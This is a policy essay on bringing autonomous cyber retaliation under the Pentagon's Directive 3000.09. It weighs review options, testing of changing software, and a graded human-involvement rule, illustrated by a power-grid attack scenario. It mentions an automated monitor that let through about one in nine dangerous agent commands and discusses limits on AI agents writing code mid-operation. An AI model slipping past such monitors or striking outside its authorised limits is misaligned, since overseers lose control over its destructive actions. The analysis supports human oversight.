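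The Pentagon could end the cyber exclusion in Directive 3000.09, which would apply the directive's existing tests and senior reviews to autonomous cyber systems. Officials could do this without a new law during the annual review that President Trump ordered. But the change would not cover software that publishes accusations or require a person to review each strike. Programme managers could also raise the speed objection again under the directive's main standard, the appropriate level of human judgment. Tan notes that this level depends partly on the time available to engage, so managers could argue that a system built to strike in seconds needs hardly any. Reviewers should ask them why the system has to strike that quickly.

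Network defenders might also worry that ending the exclusion would slow their ordinary work. A program that isolates an infected computer is not a weapon in any normal sense, but cautious officials might send it for review anyway. Delay in defence can do harm, as the US Navy found with Welchia. The Pentagon could avoid most of this burden by stating in the directive that actions confined to Pentagon networks remain exempt.

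A separate rule for autonomous cyber operations could apply to acts instead of weapons. It could cover beacons, uninvited repairs and publication as well as destructive malware, whether or not the software used AI. Japan's law on entering foreign computers shows that a government can write detailed public rules of this kind. But a new rule takes time to write and may overlap with old ones or leave a gap between them, as the 2024 framework arguably did for malware.

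The Pentagon could instead rely on its existing approvals for operations. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials authorise offensive cyber operations in the same way as operations on land, at sea or in the air. The people who give these approvals may know about current intelligence, diplomatic talks and other agencies' operations that a tester could not have known about months earlier. For a single operation that people have planned, their approval is probably the best check available. But the comparison with physical operations is incomplete, because autonomous malware, unlike an autonomous missile, reaches its commander without the tests that the directive requires. Secret orders may also allow one approval to cover thousands of strikes, and outsiders cannot find out whether they do.

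A separate rule fits the problem best, because only a rule based on acts would cover disclosure and uninvited repairs. It should borrow the directive's testing requirements. Ending the exclusion would still be worthwhile in the meantime, since officials could do it sooner. Individual operations would need their usual approvals in either case.

Secrecy makes all three options harder to judge. Attackers could exploit a fully public rule, for example by routing more traffic through hospitals if they knew that the software would never act against one. But a government could publish who must approve each kind of act and keep its target lists, alarm thresholds and tools secret. Learning that an officer reviews every destructive strike would help an attacker very little, and it might give rival governments some reassurance if they believed it.

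### Testing software that keeps changing

Cyber tools can change every week, so a full weapons test after every change would suit them badly. The Pentagon has already adopted a different approach for its software in general, in an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and keep monitoring how AI systems perform in operation.

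Retaliatory software could follow the same pattern, much as Gregory Allen proposed for machine-learning weapons. Once senior officials had approved the system and its limits, engineers would test every new version on a standard set of cases, including a hijacked hospital server, forged evidence like the header in Olympic Destroyer and an overnight backup that looks like theft. The officials would review only later changes to the limits or to the model that makes the decisions. Software could run the tests quickly, but attackers would keep inventing deceptions that the set did not include.

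This approach works less well for an AI agent that writes code during an operation. The instruction appears to concern code that developers add to a system, and a person could not review a program that the agent wrote two seconds before using it. A separate program therefore has to enforce the limits by blocking forbidden targets and effects, whatever code the agent writes. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, which shows that such a program can be a useful veto. But it let through about one in nine, so it would be a poor substitute for human review of a destructive strike.

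### A graded rule and an attack on a power grid

One hypothetical rule would combine these ideas by requiring more human involvement as the possible harm to others grows. Blocking would be automatic. Acting on a third party's machine would need pre-authorisation with limits on target, effect, duration and number of uses. Damage or disclosure would need human review. If an act fell into two categories, the stricter requirement would apply.

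The rule works sensibly in the hospital case. The software cuts the connection at once, stays off the hospital's server, which is not on anyone's list, and leaves any accusation to the officer. The rule also fits the concerns of security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), who worried more about over-reliance on AI than about invented output. Most wanted to keep a human in the loop. According to the study, defenders can discard a false alarm, while a missed attack is far more harmful. But once the software strikes back, a false alarm can do more harm than a missed attack.

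A harder test is an attack that is already doing physical damage. Suppose an intruder in a national power grid's control network starts opening circuit breakers at two in the morning, and three towns lose electricity. The commands come through a hijacked server at a foreign shipping company. The grid's operator has agreed to let the military help defend the network.

| Act | What the rule requires | Result in the grid attack |
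|---|---|---|
| Cutting the intruder's connection | Nothing further | Happens within seconds |
| Pausing the intruder's program on the foreign server | Pre-authorisation | Happens within seconds if the limits cover that server |
| Crashing the server or wiping its disk | Human review | Waits for a duty officer |
| Naming the responsible state | Human review | Waits for officials |

Even the automatic block needs more care here than the rule implies. Cutting the wrong link could leave engineers unable to monitor the breakers or close them again, which would prolong the blackout. The grid's engineers would have to decide beforehand which links the software may cut, and check that the substations keep running without those links.

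If the intruder has a second way in that the block misses, the defender may need to act on the shipping company's server. If that company's country has consented in advance to such limited action, the software can pause the intruder's program for an hour. Otherwise, a duty officer has to seek a decision, which takes 15 minutes, and another town may lose power in that time. A government could shorten the wait by pre-authorising a pause on any server that sends destructive commands to the grid. False alarms should be rare, because opened breakers are much harder to mistake for a harmless backup than a large file transfer. But without the other country's consent, the pause would still be legally doubtful.

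Disclosure needs an exception too, so that software can automatically warn other grid operators about the malware without exposing the victim's data or accusing anyone. Accusing the responsible state can wait for human review, because the evidence will still be available the next morning.

The rule performs worst if only crashing the foreign server would stop the attack and 30 seconds remain. A duty officer could not review the strike in time, so the rule would let more towns lose power. An automatic strike would do better only if blocking had failed, the software had identified the right machine and already had access to it, and the attack still depended on commands from that machine. The fastest attacks often don't meet the last condition. If the intruder has already planted malware on the grid's own computers, set to run at 2:05, crashing a server at a shipping company will not stop it.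 The main exception is an AI agent that sends its commands live from abroad. A government worried about that case would do better to find and close the second way in beforehand than to pre-authorise destructive strikes.
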